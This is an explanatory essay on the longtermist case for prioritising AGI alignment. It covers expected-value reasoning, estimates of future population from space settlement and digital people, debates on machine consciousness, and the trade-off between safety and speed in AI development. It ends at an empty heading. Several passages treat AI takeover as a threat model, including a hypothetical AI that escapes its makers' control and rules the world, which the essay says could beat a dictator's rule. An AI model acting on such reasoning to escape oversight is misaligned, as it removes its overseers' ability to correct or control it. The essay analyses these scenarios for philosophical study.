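# The longtermist case for AGI alignment as humanity's top priority

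## The argument and the terms it uses

Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that making future AI systems pursue the right values matters more than any other work people could do today. They start from longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. They also expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across nearly all intellectual tasks, to determine whether civilisation spreads beyond Earth, what kinds of beings live in it and how well their lives go. If they are right, slightly improving the chance that AGI pursues the right values could outweigh all work on the world's other problems, from malaria to climate change.

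People who debate this case often use the same terms, especially "alignment", to mean different things. Some of their disagreements shrink once they say which meaning they intend.

### Longtermism, strong and otherwise

Longtermism on its own is a fairly modest view. Someone can accept it and still rank global poverty higher, since it makes the far future one key priority among others. The case for putting alignment first usually leans on strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of today's most important decisions. Two Oxford philosophers, Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, turned that idea into a thesis precise enough to argue about. They named it axiological strong longtermism, where "axiological" marks a claim about how good people's options are, as opposed to what people have a duty to do. The thesis concerns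 the most important decisions anyone faces today, which they take to be how a society or a donor spends money and which career a person chooses. It has two clauses:

- (i) Any option that comes close to being the best overall also comes close to being the best for the far future.
- (ii) Any option that comes close to being the best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

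Greaves and MacAskill use "the far future" to mean everything from about a hundred years from now onward. They measure benefits against a baseline in which someone wastes the money, and they judge an option by what the chooser could know at the time.

To illustrate the clauses with invented figures, suppose a government can spend a budget in three ways. Hospitals would bring 10 units of benefit within the century and 1 unit afterwards, pandemic defences 2 and 1,000, and an asteroid watch 0 and 990. Pandemic defences and the asteroid watch have by far the largest totals, at 1,002 and 990 against 11 for hospitals. They also have the largest far-future benefits, so a minister could have picked them out from the far-future figures alone, which is clause (i). Nearly all their benefit comes after the century ends, which is clause (ii). If the far-future figures were instead 1, 2 and 3, hospitals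 would win easily and both clauses would fail. The thesis compares options, so it does not imply that hospitals do little good, and whether it holds depends on the size of the far-future benefits.

Nobody knows which future will come about, so longtermists usually compare options by expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of £3. By the same rule, a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives is worth as much as saving a thousand lives for certain, and many people who accept the lottery calculation balk at this. Axiological strong longtermism does not presuppose expected value, but Greaves and MacAskill use it in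 their own calculations, and they concede that their case may depend on how they treat very small probabilities.

### Existential catastrophe, and who loses by it

Longtermists most want to avoid an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of the future's potential value. The wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) described an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

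The term "existential catastrophe" is broader than "extinction". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists cases that extinction leaves out. A nuclear war might reduce humanity to a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never re-emerging. An oppressive regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world. People would survive in both cases, but almost everything that could have made the future good would be lost.

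Greaves also points out that extinction in the biological sense is too broad a concept, because the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by other beings, including AIs, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if those beings shared the intelligence and capacity for wellbeing that make humans matter. Even an AI without feelings might create large numbers of beings with good lives. Anyone who infers an existential catastrophe from an AI takeover therefore needs to explain what the AI would do with its power.

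How bad extinction itself would be depends on a dispute in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with how many people should exist. Suppose that everyone alive in 2100 dies painlessly and nobody comes after them. On the total view, a population's value is the sum of its members' wellbeing, so adding happy lives makes the world better. The loss then includes every good life that would have followed, and those lives could account for nearly all of it. On a person-affecting view, people should make lives good but have no comparable reason to create people with good lives, so only the people who die lose something. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley think that someone with a person-affecting view should still be a strong longtermist, because AI could affect how well future people fare as well as whether there are any. Greaves and MacAskill use the total view in their main calculation.

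### AGI and the two meanings of alignment

Researchers don't agree on a threshold for AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) puts it at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of tests psychologists give people. OpenAI defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists OpenAI's definition alongside several others, and cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI has systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could easily meet one of these standards but not another.

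The exact threshold for AGI matters less to the longtermist argument than what comes after it. Greaves and MacAskill focus on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. They treat human-level AI as the likely route to it, since such a system might design better versions of itself.

"Alignment" is a more confusing term because it has two senses. Technical alignment means getting an AI to try to do what its developers or users intend, whether or not that is good. A value-aligned future is one whose most powerful decision-makers, human or AI, pursue what is good or what people would endorse on reflection. Suppose a dictator's engineers build the first superintelligence, and he orders it to keep his ideology in force forever. If it understands the order and carries it out faithfully, the engineers have achieved technical alignment, but the future is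 far from value-aligned. Greaves and MacAskill discuss a nearly identical case, in which a leader hands society over to an AI successor designed to have his goals.

Conversely, an unaligned AI could have good goals, because the term means only that its goals differ from those its makers intended. An AI that escaped its makers' control and then ran the world for everyone's benefit would be unaligned, and its rule could be better than the dictator's.

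Longtermists have used both meanings. In 2021 Greaves and colleagues wrote of raising the chances that AI systems are "aligned with the right values". In the same year Greaves and MacAskill described AI safety research as work on getting AI systems to do what people intend. A laboratory could build AI systems that always do what people intend and still not have aligned them with the right values.

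### The premises

Authors differ in wording and emphasis, but the argument comes down to six premises and a conclusion:

1. The future could be vast. Civilisation could last for millions of years or far longer, settle other star systems, and include digital people: conscious beings that run on computers, with moral status comparable to that of humans today.
2. AGI will decide whether that future comes about, and in what form.
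3. How good the future is will depend on the values of whoever, or whatever, is in control of it.
4. Those values would last. Longtermists speak of lock-in, a state of the world that would persist for an extremely long time once reached.
5. Work done today can change the odds.
6. Expected value should set priorities.
7. So making AGI pursue the right values comes first.

Later events swamp the effects of most things people do today, so a sceptic can fairly ask why alignment research should be any different. The answer depends on lock-in, which Greaves and colleagues illustrate with a golf ball on a windy green. While the ball is on the turf, the wind keeps moving it, so a nudge now makes little difference to where it will be in an hour. But if the ball drops into a hole, it stays there, so a nudge that changes which hole it drops into has a lasting effect. They call such holes persistent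 states. Extinction is one, and a world under the lasting control of one AI would be another. If the world won't reach a persistent state, or will reach the same one whatever anyone does, the effects of alignment work will fade like those of most other work.

Four of the premises are factual, though nobody can test them by experiment: the future could be vast, AGI will decide it, values would last, and present work can change the odds. The premise that expected value should set priorities is a claim about how to choose under uncertainty. The step from a vast future to a vastly valuable one also depends on an unlisted moral assumption, the total view or something close to it.

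Even if all true, the six premises show only that alignment work could have a very large expected value. To be humanity's top priority, it must also have a higher expected value, per dollar or per year of someone's career, than every other use of the same resources, including rival longtermist projects such as preventing engineered pandemics.

### The gain from alignment work

A simple formula shows what the argument needs. Suppose there are only two outcomes. With probability p, unaligned AI ends up in control and the future has value V_U. Otherwise technical alignment succeeds and the future has value V_A. The expected value of the future is then (1 − p) × V_A + p × V_U. If alignment work lowers p by an amount Δp, it moves that much probability from the unaligned outcome to the aligned one, and the gain is

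Δp × (V_A − V_U)

V_A is the value of a future in which AI is "aligned" only in the technical sense. It averages over everything people might do with obedient AI, including the dictator's empire. V_U likewise averages over everything unaligned AI might do, from wiping out all conscious life to filling the galaxy with it.

The bracketed term matters just as much as Δp, although the debate over AI risk tends to focus on Δp, which depends on how likely a takeover is and how much research can help. The table below uses invented figures. The best feasible future is worth 100, a future with nothing of value is worth 0, and alignment work lowers the probability of an unaligned outcome by one percentage point.

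| Aligned and unaligned futures | V_A | V_U | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superb if aligned, worthless if not | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Superb if aligned, nearly as good if not | 100 | 90 | 0.1 |
| Mediocre if aligned, worthless if not | 10 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Mediocre if aligned, full of suffering if not | 10 | −100 | 1.1 |
| Mediocre if aligned, somewhat better if not | 10 | 30 | −0.2 |

The same research succeeds equally in every row, but it is worth ten times as much in the first row as in the second or third, and it does harm in the last.

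Greaves and MacAskill use nearly this formula to estimate the value of AI safety spending. They put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the coming century at 0.1% or more, and suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Multiplying the two gives a Δp of 0.001%, or one in 100,000. A $100 donation is a ten-millionth of the billion, so its Δp is one in a trillion. If the future population is 10^14 lives, their most restricted estimate, that is as good as saving 100 lives. The same $100 spent on malaria bednets, their benchmark for doing good in the near term, saves about 0.025 lives. They admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports the inputs for AI, and offer them as deliberately cautious judgements.

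To get 100 lives from the calculation, they have to set the bracketed term, V_A − V_U, equal to the whole future population, with each life counting as much as a life saved today. That amounts to setting V_U at zero. They are entitled to do so because they count only catastrophes at least as bad as extinction. Yet a few paragraphs earlier they describe an AI that takes over the world, settles the stars and keeps an enormous workforce of other AIs, whose welfare may well matter morally. Such a takeover is worth zero only if those AIs' lives have no value on balance, or if the good and bad lives cancel out. So anyone who puts a forecast of the probability of AI takeover into this calculation needs a further argument for keeping V_U at zero.

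The formula also omits work that might raise V_A without changing p, for instance by making it harder for one person to seize control of obedient AI. It gives only the gain from alignment, but ranking priorities requires a comparable estimate for each alternative.

### How the argument developed

Bostrom's 2003 paper sets out the basic argument, though it hardly mentions AI. He reasoned that a civilisation spread across the local supercluster of galaxies could support astronomical numbers of people, and that for a standard utilitarian "priority number one, two, three and four" should therefore be to reduce existential risk, ahead even of speeding up technology. He assumed that those people would have lives worth living, which he considered a weak assumption. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he argued that many theories of value, not only utilitarianism, give even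 small reductions in existential risk enormous expected value. In the same year, the philosopher Nick Beckstead argued that humanity's long-term trajectory matters most, including the quality of the future as well as its existence. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the classic account of AI takeover. MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in 2017, and his 2021 paper with Greaves aimed to show that the conclusion holds under a much wider range of moral and empirical views than Bostrom's.

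Since then the discussion has turned to how far the case extends. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney 2023) observed that the standard version concerns a small set of risks and a small set of choices. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025) brought critics and supporters together. MacAskill (2025), himself part of the movement, questioned its focus on avoiding catastrophe in *Introducing Better Futures*. He argues that humanity could avoid both extinction and AI takeover and still end up with a small fraction of the value it could have had, which makes work on what he calls Flourishing roughly comparable in priority to work on Surviving. Bostrom had assumed that the future would be good if it happened at all, whereas MacAskill asks how large V_A is.

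## The size of the future: space settlement and digital people

The gain from alignment work grows with the value at stake, and on the total view most of that value comes from the number of people who might one day live. Estimates of that number run from 10^14 to beyond 10^50. Nearly all of the spread comes from whether an estimate assumes that civilisation settles space and that people can run on computers.

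### Bostrom's calculation

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom asked how many lives go unlived for every century that humanity delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. His calculation has three steps:

1. The supercluster contains about 10^13 stars.
2. With advanced nanotechnology, a civilisation could build a planet-sized computer around each star and get 10^42 operations per second out of it. All the stars together would then supply 10^13 × 10^42 = 10^55 operations per second.
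3. A human brain performs roughly 10^17 operations per second or fewer, and simulating the person's surroundings adds little. Dividing 10^55 by 10^17 gives 10^38 minds running at once.

If each of those minds lives for a century, every century of delay costs 10^38 lives, or about 10^29 per second.

The inputs are uncertain, but the estimated loss would remain enormous even if they were very wrong. Bostrom took the figure of 10^42 from an unpublished manuscript, and estimates of the brain's processing power vary. If simulating a brain took a million times more computing than he supposed, the loss would still be 10^32 lives per century. He also considered a larger figure, 10^46, from a paper that based it on the rate at which the supercluster's entropy increases. He did not use it because it assumed that a civilisation could use all of the lost entropy, which no known technology comes close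 to doing.

For readers who doubt that a person could exist in a computer, Bostrom also gave a biological version of the estimate. He assumed that 10^10 people could live around an average star, slightly more than live on Earth now. The supercluster would then hold 10^23 people at a time, and each second of delay would prevent more than 10^13 lives. In his figures, computers multiply the population by 10^15. Both versions estimate how many people could live, and the number who ever will may be far smaller.

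### Newberry's six scenarios

Bostrom estimated a rate of loss. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimated totals, by multiplying how long civilisation might last by how many lives it could support per century. Greaves and MacAskill took six of his scenarios:

| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
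| Earth, digital | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, digital | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, digital | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

Newberry assumed that humanity would last a million years on Earth, in line with other mammal species, with a steady population of 11 billion, which the United Nations projects for 2100. For the Solar System, he based the population on available energy. The sun puts out about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so he allowed for two billion times as many people, or roughly 2 × 10^19, and expected them to live in artificial habitats. He put the lifespan of such a civilisation between a million years and the five billion left in the sun's main lifetime, and used the midpoint, 2.5 billion years. (The table has 10^8 centuries in one row and 10^7 in the next because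 he rounded this figure up in one and down in the other.) A civilisation across the Milky Way could last until stars stop forming, ten trillion years from now. For the digital rows, he assumed that 1% of the available sunlight goes to running digital people, who each need about 20 watts, as a human brain does.

The biological Milky Way row appears to contain an error. Newberry multiplies the Solar System's population by the number of stars in the galaxy, about 10^11. That gives 2 × 10^30 lives per century, but he wrote 10^25. Correcting this brings the row's total to about 10^41 lives. Newberry warned that his report was a working draft and probably contained errors, and Greaves and MacAskill copied his figure.

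On Newberry's assumptions, settlement accounts for almost all of the increase in the number of lives once the table is corrected. In the published table, going from Earth to the Milky Way multiplies the number of lives by 10^22, and making the Milky Way's people digital multiplies it by another 10^9. With the corrected row, settlement multiplies the number by 10^27 and digital people multiply it by about 10^4, the same as on Earth.

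Bostrom's digital multiplier, 10^15, is far larger than Newberry's 10^4, mainly because their estimates of the biological population differ. Bostrom put 10^10 biological people around each star and Newberry 2 × 10^19, while their figures for digital minds are closer, at 10^25 and 10^23 per star. Biological people would come much closer to digital people in number if they could build habitats that catch all of a star's light than if they needed planets. Greaves and MacAskill cite a count of at least 250 million rocky planets in the Milky Way's habitable zones. With 10^10 people on each, the galaxy would hold about 10^18 people at a time, a trillionth of what Newberry's method implies.

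### Why the largest scenario dominates the average

Averaging over these scenarios requires a probability for each, but the probabilities matter less than one might expect. Greaves and MacAskill note that a 50% chance of having no future people only halves the expected number. A small chance of a much larger future has a much bigger effect. If the baseline is 10 billion people per century for a million years, adding a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years raises the expected number a hundredfold. Likewise, a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way with biological people contributes 10^32 lives on the published figures, so many that the Earthbound scenario adds almost nothing to the total.

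They therefore argued that any reasonable estimate must be at least 10^24, and used that as their main estimate instead of calculating an average. A one-in-a-thousand chance of the biological Solar System scenario is enough to reach it. They added two lower estimates so that their case would not depend on small probabilities of exotic futures. The low estimate, 10^18, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System, with no digital people and no wider settlement. The restricted estimate, 10^14, covers Earth alone.

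"Any reasonable estimate" may be too strong. Newberry imagines an extremely conservative reader who gives settling the Solar System a 1 in 10,000 chance, rules out anything larger and expects almost no resources to go to digital people. He puts this reader's expected future at 10^28 lives, but the inputs he lists give about 10^23. That is below Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, though still a hundred thousand times their low one. Newberry's own overall figure, around 10^30, is puzzlingly low. He considers it overconfident to dismiss either galactic settlement or digital people, yet a one-in-a-million chance of digital people settling the Milky Way would alone contribute 10^39 lives. He also gives estimates for settling other galaxies, which Greaves and MacAskill leave out, and these reach 10^54.

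The Doomsday Argument, which Newberry credits to Brandon Carter, is an objection to all such figures. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If another 10^14 are to come, everyone alive today is among the first 0.1% or so of all humans. Being that early would be surprising, which seems to be evidence that the total will be smaller. Newberry replies that observers should reason as if they were drawn at random from all possible observers. This makes worlds more likely in proportion to their population, which exactly cancels the effect, but the principle is controversial. He adds that the Doomsday Argument sets only a starting probability, which should then be revised using physics and biology. He also notes that the argument, taken literally, implies an infinite expected population, because its probabilities fall so slowly for very large totals. That won't reassure people who already distrust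 averages that depend on remote possibilities.

### How a civilisation might settle space

Greaves and MacAskill base their claim that space settlement is feasible partly on *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which argues that a civilisation could start settling every reachable galaxy with the resources of one solar system. The plan relies on self-replicating probes, which would land on an asteroid or planet, mine it and build copies of themselves.

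The first step is to collect energy. Robots build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine the planet and throw material into orbit, where it becomes more solar collectors. The collectors beam power back, which speeds up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that each batch of material takes five years to process and that only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting it. Growth is still exponential, and within 31 years Mercury has been dismantled and a swarm of collectors surrounds the sun.

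The swarm then powers electromagnetic launchers that fire probes straight at distant galaxies. Each probe carries a replicator that weighs 30 grams, including its AI, and a rocket for slowing down on arrival. The type of rocket limits how fast the probe can travel and still stop. Slower probes can't reach as far, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach.

| Rocket for slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the launch energy |
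|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

A probe that arrives safely builds its own swarm and sends copies of itself to the other stars in its new galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg think two or three generations of probes could reach nearly every accessible star.

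None of this hardware exists. The method, called exploratory engineering, is to look for designs that known physics permits and future engineers could plausibly build. It depends on the assumptions that people will eventually be able to reproduce whatever nature does, and that they can automate any task they can perform. Living things provide some support for this, since an acorn weighing a gram assembles a large structure out of soil, air and sunlight. But a probe would have to start with bare rock, without the ecosystem that surrounds an acorn.

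Replicator mass turns out not to be critical. With a 500-tonne replicator, based on a cautious design from 1980, collecting the launch energy takes between roughly 750 and 11,400 years, still nothing on a cosmic scale. Armstrong and Sandberg consider rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the weakest parts of the plan, since small errors in either have enormous effects. To stop from 50% of light speed, a fission probe needs a starting mass of about 31 tonnes. To stop from 80% it needs 32 million tonnes. Dust behaves in a similar way. The number of probes needed for one to get through is

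R = exp(d × A × ρ)

where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the density of dust grains large enough to destroy it. For the fastest probes on the longest trips R is about 31, and they round it up to 40. If dangerous dust were ten times denser, R would be about 7 × 10^14 for each galaxy. They accept that journeys beyond the Milky Way's immediate neighbours would then become problematic. Newberry's Milky Way scenarios would survive, since trips within one galaxy don't call for such speeds or distances.

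Even if settlement is possible, people may not want to fill the space. Newberry's totals require the population to stay at the limit of what the available energy supports for most of the civilisation's life. Greaves and MacAskill mention the conjecture that the human population will fall after 2100, as richer societies have fewer children. Armstrong and Sandberg reply to doubts about motive that even if most of a civilisation is content to stay at home, some group will want to spread its religion, escape its rulers or create as much value as it can, and that a small group could launch the probes once energy is abundant. This is a fair argument that someone would send probes, but it gives much less reason to expect those probes to create 10^45 people.

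### Other civilisations

If settling galaxies is this easy, other civilizations should have done it already. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached the Milky Way from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. For probes that set out five billion years ago at 99% of light speed, the figure is 388 million galaxies. These results strengthen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of other intelligent life in a universe with so many stars.

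Humanity's prospects depend partly on why we see no other civilisations. If intelligent life is extraordinarily rare, other galaxies are unoccupied and the future could be even larger than most longtermists suppose. If some limit on technology makes long voyages impossible, only the Earth and perhaps Solar System scenarios remain. Civilisations may also tend to destroy themselves before they can spread, or an early one may have placed hidden probes everywhere to stop later ones from building their own. Armstrong and Sandberg think their result makes the technological limit and self-destruction less likely, since either would have to apply to nearly every civilisation in millions of galaxies. But someone who already seriously doubted that long voyages were feasible can take the absence of visible civilisations as a reason to keep doubting.

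Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a deliberately simple model by David Kipping. Its key parameters are the rate at which galaxies go from empty to occupied, the speed at which probes spread and the date the first ones appear. Nobody has observed a case from which to estimate any of them.

Bostrom noted in 2003 that the larger the region counted, the less certain it is that no other civilisation will settle it first, which was one reason he counted only the Virgo Supercluster. His much larger later estimate, in *How big is the cosmic endowment?*, assumes that the observable universe contains no other civilisations. Competition therefore reduces the largest estimates most. It also means that the estimates don't directly measure what would be lost if humanity never expanded. If aliens would otherwise fill a distant galaxy with good lives, the loss from humanity's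 failure to get there is only the difference in value between the two uses of the galaxy, which could be small or even negative.

### Digital people

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, popularised the term "digital people". His *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes the central case as a computer simulation of a particular person in a virtual environment, who reacts to virtual hunger or a virtual inbox just as the original would. Such a simulation might be made by scanning the person's brain. Karnofsky also includes minds that are not copied from a human and may differ from humans in many ways, as long as they are properly thought of as humanity's descendants.

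Like other software, digital people could be copied exactly and run faster or slower than a biological brain. They matter so much to forecasts of space settlement because they could live anywhere a computer can run. Armstrong and Sandberg reckon that a ship with human crews, life support and a factory would weigh thousands of tons and bring many social problems. Digital people would weigh almost nothing when stored as data. Armstrong and Sandberg put the connections in a human brain at about 100 terabytes, and estimate that one gram of diamond, with two types of carbon atom serving as ones and zeros, could store all the world's data plus the brain data of everyone in Britain.

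The two assumptions behind the big numbers are therefore not independent. Newberry treats them as if they were and calls this conservative, because digital people would make settlement easier. By the same reasoning, if people can't run on computers, biological people are also less likely to settle the Milky Way, since someone would have to get living bodies across interstellar space or grow them at the other end.

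Karnofsky concedes in his *Digital People FAQ*, on the blog Cold Takes, that digital people are impossible today and that neuroscientists know too little about the brain to copy one. He would still bet that they will become possible eventually, perhaps within decades if advanced AI speeds up research. Newberry infers a non-negligible chance of digital people mainly from surveys in which machine learning experts expected human-level AI. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the experts were forecasting what machines could do, and a machine could do everything a person does without feeling anything.

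### Whether a program can be conscious

The programs in the digital scenarios must be conscious for their lives to matter in the way human lives do. In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill could say that the leading theories in the philosophy of mind supported digital consciousness. They had in mind views of the kind called computational functionalism, which holds that consciousness arises whenever the right kinds of computation occur, whatever carries them out. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) describes this as the dominant framework in recent decades.

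Karnofsky's FAQ defends digital consciousness with a thought experiment that the philosopher David Chalmers also uses. One neuron in someone's brain is replaced with an electronic device that takes the same inputs and sends the same outputs, so the person behaves exactly as before. The other neurons are then replaced one at a time. The person can never remark that their experience is fading, because the devices rule out any change in behaviour. If it is absurd to think that someone's experience could vanish without their noticing, the fully electronic brain must be conscious, and so must the same pattern of signals running on a computer. Karnofsky also asks readers to imagine arguing with their own digital copy. The copy would insist that it was conscious for the same reasons as the original, so it is unclear what would entitle the original to disagree.

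Opponents can dispute even the first replacement. In *Digital people*, Long (2022) contrasts Karnofsky's argument with the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that the brain's chemical and biological details are essential to how it functions, so silicon parts could not simply take over. Similarly, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* that some neurons interact with the body's metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to include metabolism too. A functionalist can accept this and simulate the metabolism as well, which would take more computing power. Bostrom's figure of 10^17 operations per second might therefore be much too low, but his total is large enough to tolerate that kind of error.

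Seth's main objection, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), is that computation is not enough for consciousness, which he argues depends on our nature as living organisms. On this view, called biological naturalism, the brain's predictions and its model of itself help a fragile body keep itself alive. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sums up the requirement as having "skin in the game". A program has no body or metabolism to maintain.

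Each side of the debate over simulated consciousness has a favourite analogy. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) argues that a simulated stomach digests nothing, because digestion takes real acids and enzymes. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really does add. Both examples are correct, but neither helps to answer whether consciousness is more like digestion or addition.

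Recent AI has moved opinion somewhat towards the view that consciousness depends on biology. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* describes this view, biological naturalism, as gaining ground, and suggests that machines that pass the Turing test without being conscious have shaken the foundations of functionalism. Such machines do show that fluent conversation is poor evidence of experience. But functionalists need only claim that the right computation is sufficient for consciousness, and a chatbot may be running the wrong one. A faithful simulation of a human brain is a much better candidate. Seth thinks that conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories and becomes more plausible as AI grows more like a brain or more like a living thing. Digital people would be the most contested case, because they would be very like a brain but not alive.

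Biological naturalists also disagree about which feature of life matters. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's defence of the view but thinks his reliance on the idea of the brain as a prediction machine is probably a mistake. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems, in which case engineers could in principle build them. *From cacophony to hierarchy* reads biological naturalism as a kind of functionalism in which the relevant functions are those of an organism, though something other than flesh might perform them. It also reports a proposal by Milinkovic and Aru (2026) that consciousness may need a biological style of computation. Software on an ordinary digital computer can ignore the physics of the chip, whereas a brain's computation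 is harder to separate from its physics.

Some views of consciousness fall between "only biology" and "any computer". As *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out, someone can be a computational functionalist and still deny that ordinary digital hardware could be conscious, or reject functionalism and still allow it. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) concludes that running on digital hardware does not by itself rule out consciousness or guarantee it. These intermediate views complicate longtermist estimates. If artificial people are possible but need metabolism-like upkeep or special hardware, they may lack the qualities that made digital people so useful for settlement, such as easy copying and the ability to travel as data.

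Even with all this uncertainty, the expected number of future lives remains enormous. Giving digital consciousness only a 10% chance cuts the digital Milky Way's contribution from 10^45 lives to 10^44. Ruling it out entirely still leaves the biological Milky Way, with 10^36 lives on the published figures or 10^41 on the corrected ones, though there is then less reason to think anyone would settle the galaxy.

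The uncertainty matters much more to the value of any particular future. Karnofsky notes in his FAQ that digital people who were not conscious would still believe they were, and could spread through space and determine what happens to everyone else. AI that obeyed its makers perfectly might help them fill the galaxy with digital people. If the biological naturalists are right, that future would contain very few conscious beings, and V_A, the value of a future with technically aligned AI, would be a tiny fraction of what its builders believed.

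## Why safety is ranked above speed

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argues that avoiding self-destruction matters more than settling space sooner, even though he estimates that every second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster means 10^29 fewer lives. On his figures, a rise in productivity that brought settlement forward by one second would do more good, in utilitarian terms, than almost any charity. The same reasoning would favour building AGI as soon as possible, since it could speed up every technology that settlement needs. But a civilisation that started late would lose only a small fraction of its future, whereas one that destroyed itself would lose all of it.

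### What a year of delay costs on the total view

Bostrom's 10^38 lives per century come to 10^36 per year. Galaxies last for billions of years, but a single billion is enough to show how the comparison works:

1. Over a billion years, the supercluster could support 10^9 × 10^36 = 10^45 lives.
2. Starting one year late loses 10^36 of them, or one in a billion.
3. One percentage point of existential risk loses 1% of them in expectation, which is 10^43.
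4. Dividing 10^43 by 10^36 gives 10^7, so removing that percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years.

More generally, if the resources would last T years and yield about the same value each year, a delay of d years is worthwhile when it lowers existential risk by more than

Δp = d / T

If T is one billion years, a one-year delay breaks even if it cuts risk by one in a billion. Other estimates of T make the required cut smaller. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Bostrom's argument, which draws on the AI researcher Paul Christiano, puts the loss at about one part in 10 billion per year. The universe is roughly 10 billion years old, so it would be surprising if its resources were running down much faster than that, and astronomers see no sign that they are. Newberry's estimate of ten trillion years for a civilisation across the Milky Way would lower the required cut to one in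 ten trillion.

These thresholds assume that nothing else goes wrong during the wait. If nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe per decade, and a successful AGI would end that risk, each year of delay reduces the future's expected value by about one ten-thousandth. That is 100,000 times the loss from idle stars, so on the total view other catastrophes are a much stronger reason to hurry. To make up for it, a year's delay has to lower AI risk by at least 0.01 percentage points. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) studies this trade-off, and in its model humanity should keep waiting until another year of safety work would remove no more risk than the year itself adds. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to deploy AGI at a risk of a few percent.

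The one-in-a-billion figure also depends on treating a future under unaligned AI as worthless. If that future would be worth 90% as much as one under aligned AI, the break-even rises to a still tiny one in 100 million. But if it would be worth at least as much, there is no benefit in delaying AI for the sake of alignment.

Ranking safety above speed doesn't necessarily mean slowing down, because some safety work causes no delay and some delays could increase the risk. The calculation implies only that if a delay lowers the risk, even very slightly, the galaxies it would leave unsettled are no reason to reject it.

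### What it costs people alive today

A person-affecting view doesn't count the lives of people who might never exist, so delay looks much worse. Bostrom reasoned in 2003 that if nobody now alive will benefit from settling space, each of them would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, a disaster comparable in scale to poverty and disease. But he thought it unwise to put the chance of a breakthrough in life extension during their lifetimes below about 1%. Someone with a person-affecting view should therefore care about speed as well as safety, because people who die before the breakthrough miss out on it.

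Current death rates give a rough break-even. About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, or 62 million a year out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. Suppose that AGI would end these deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. A year's delay costs 62 million lives, and lowering the risk by Δp saves Δp × 8.2 billion. The two are equal when

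Δp = 62 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0075

To be worthwhile, a one-year delay has to lower the risk by about three-quarters of a percentage point. That is 7.5 million times the threshold on the total view, but still small compared with the risks that many AI researchers worry about.

The figure depends on several assumptions:

- AGI would prevent nearly all deaths. If it prevented half of them, the threshold would halve. A wait for clinical trials makes no difference as long as delaying AGI by a year also delays the cures by a year.
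- A failure would kill everyone. If it killed half of humanity, the threshold would double.
- AGI would almost certainly go well. People who die during a delay would have lived only if it had, so a 20% risk of failure lowers the threshold to 0.6 percentage points.
- Each death is an equal loss. Many of those who die in a given year are old, so this holds only if AGI could make them young again. If it merely cured their last illness, they would lose much less by missing it.
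- Medicine would make no comparable progress without AGI.

### Bostrom's surgery patient

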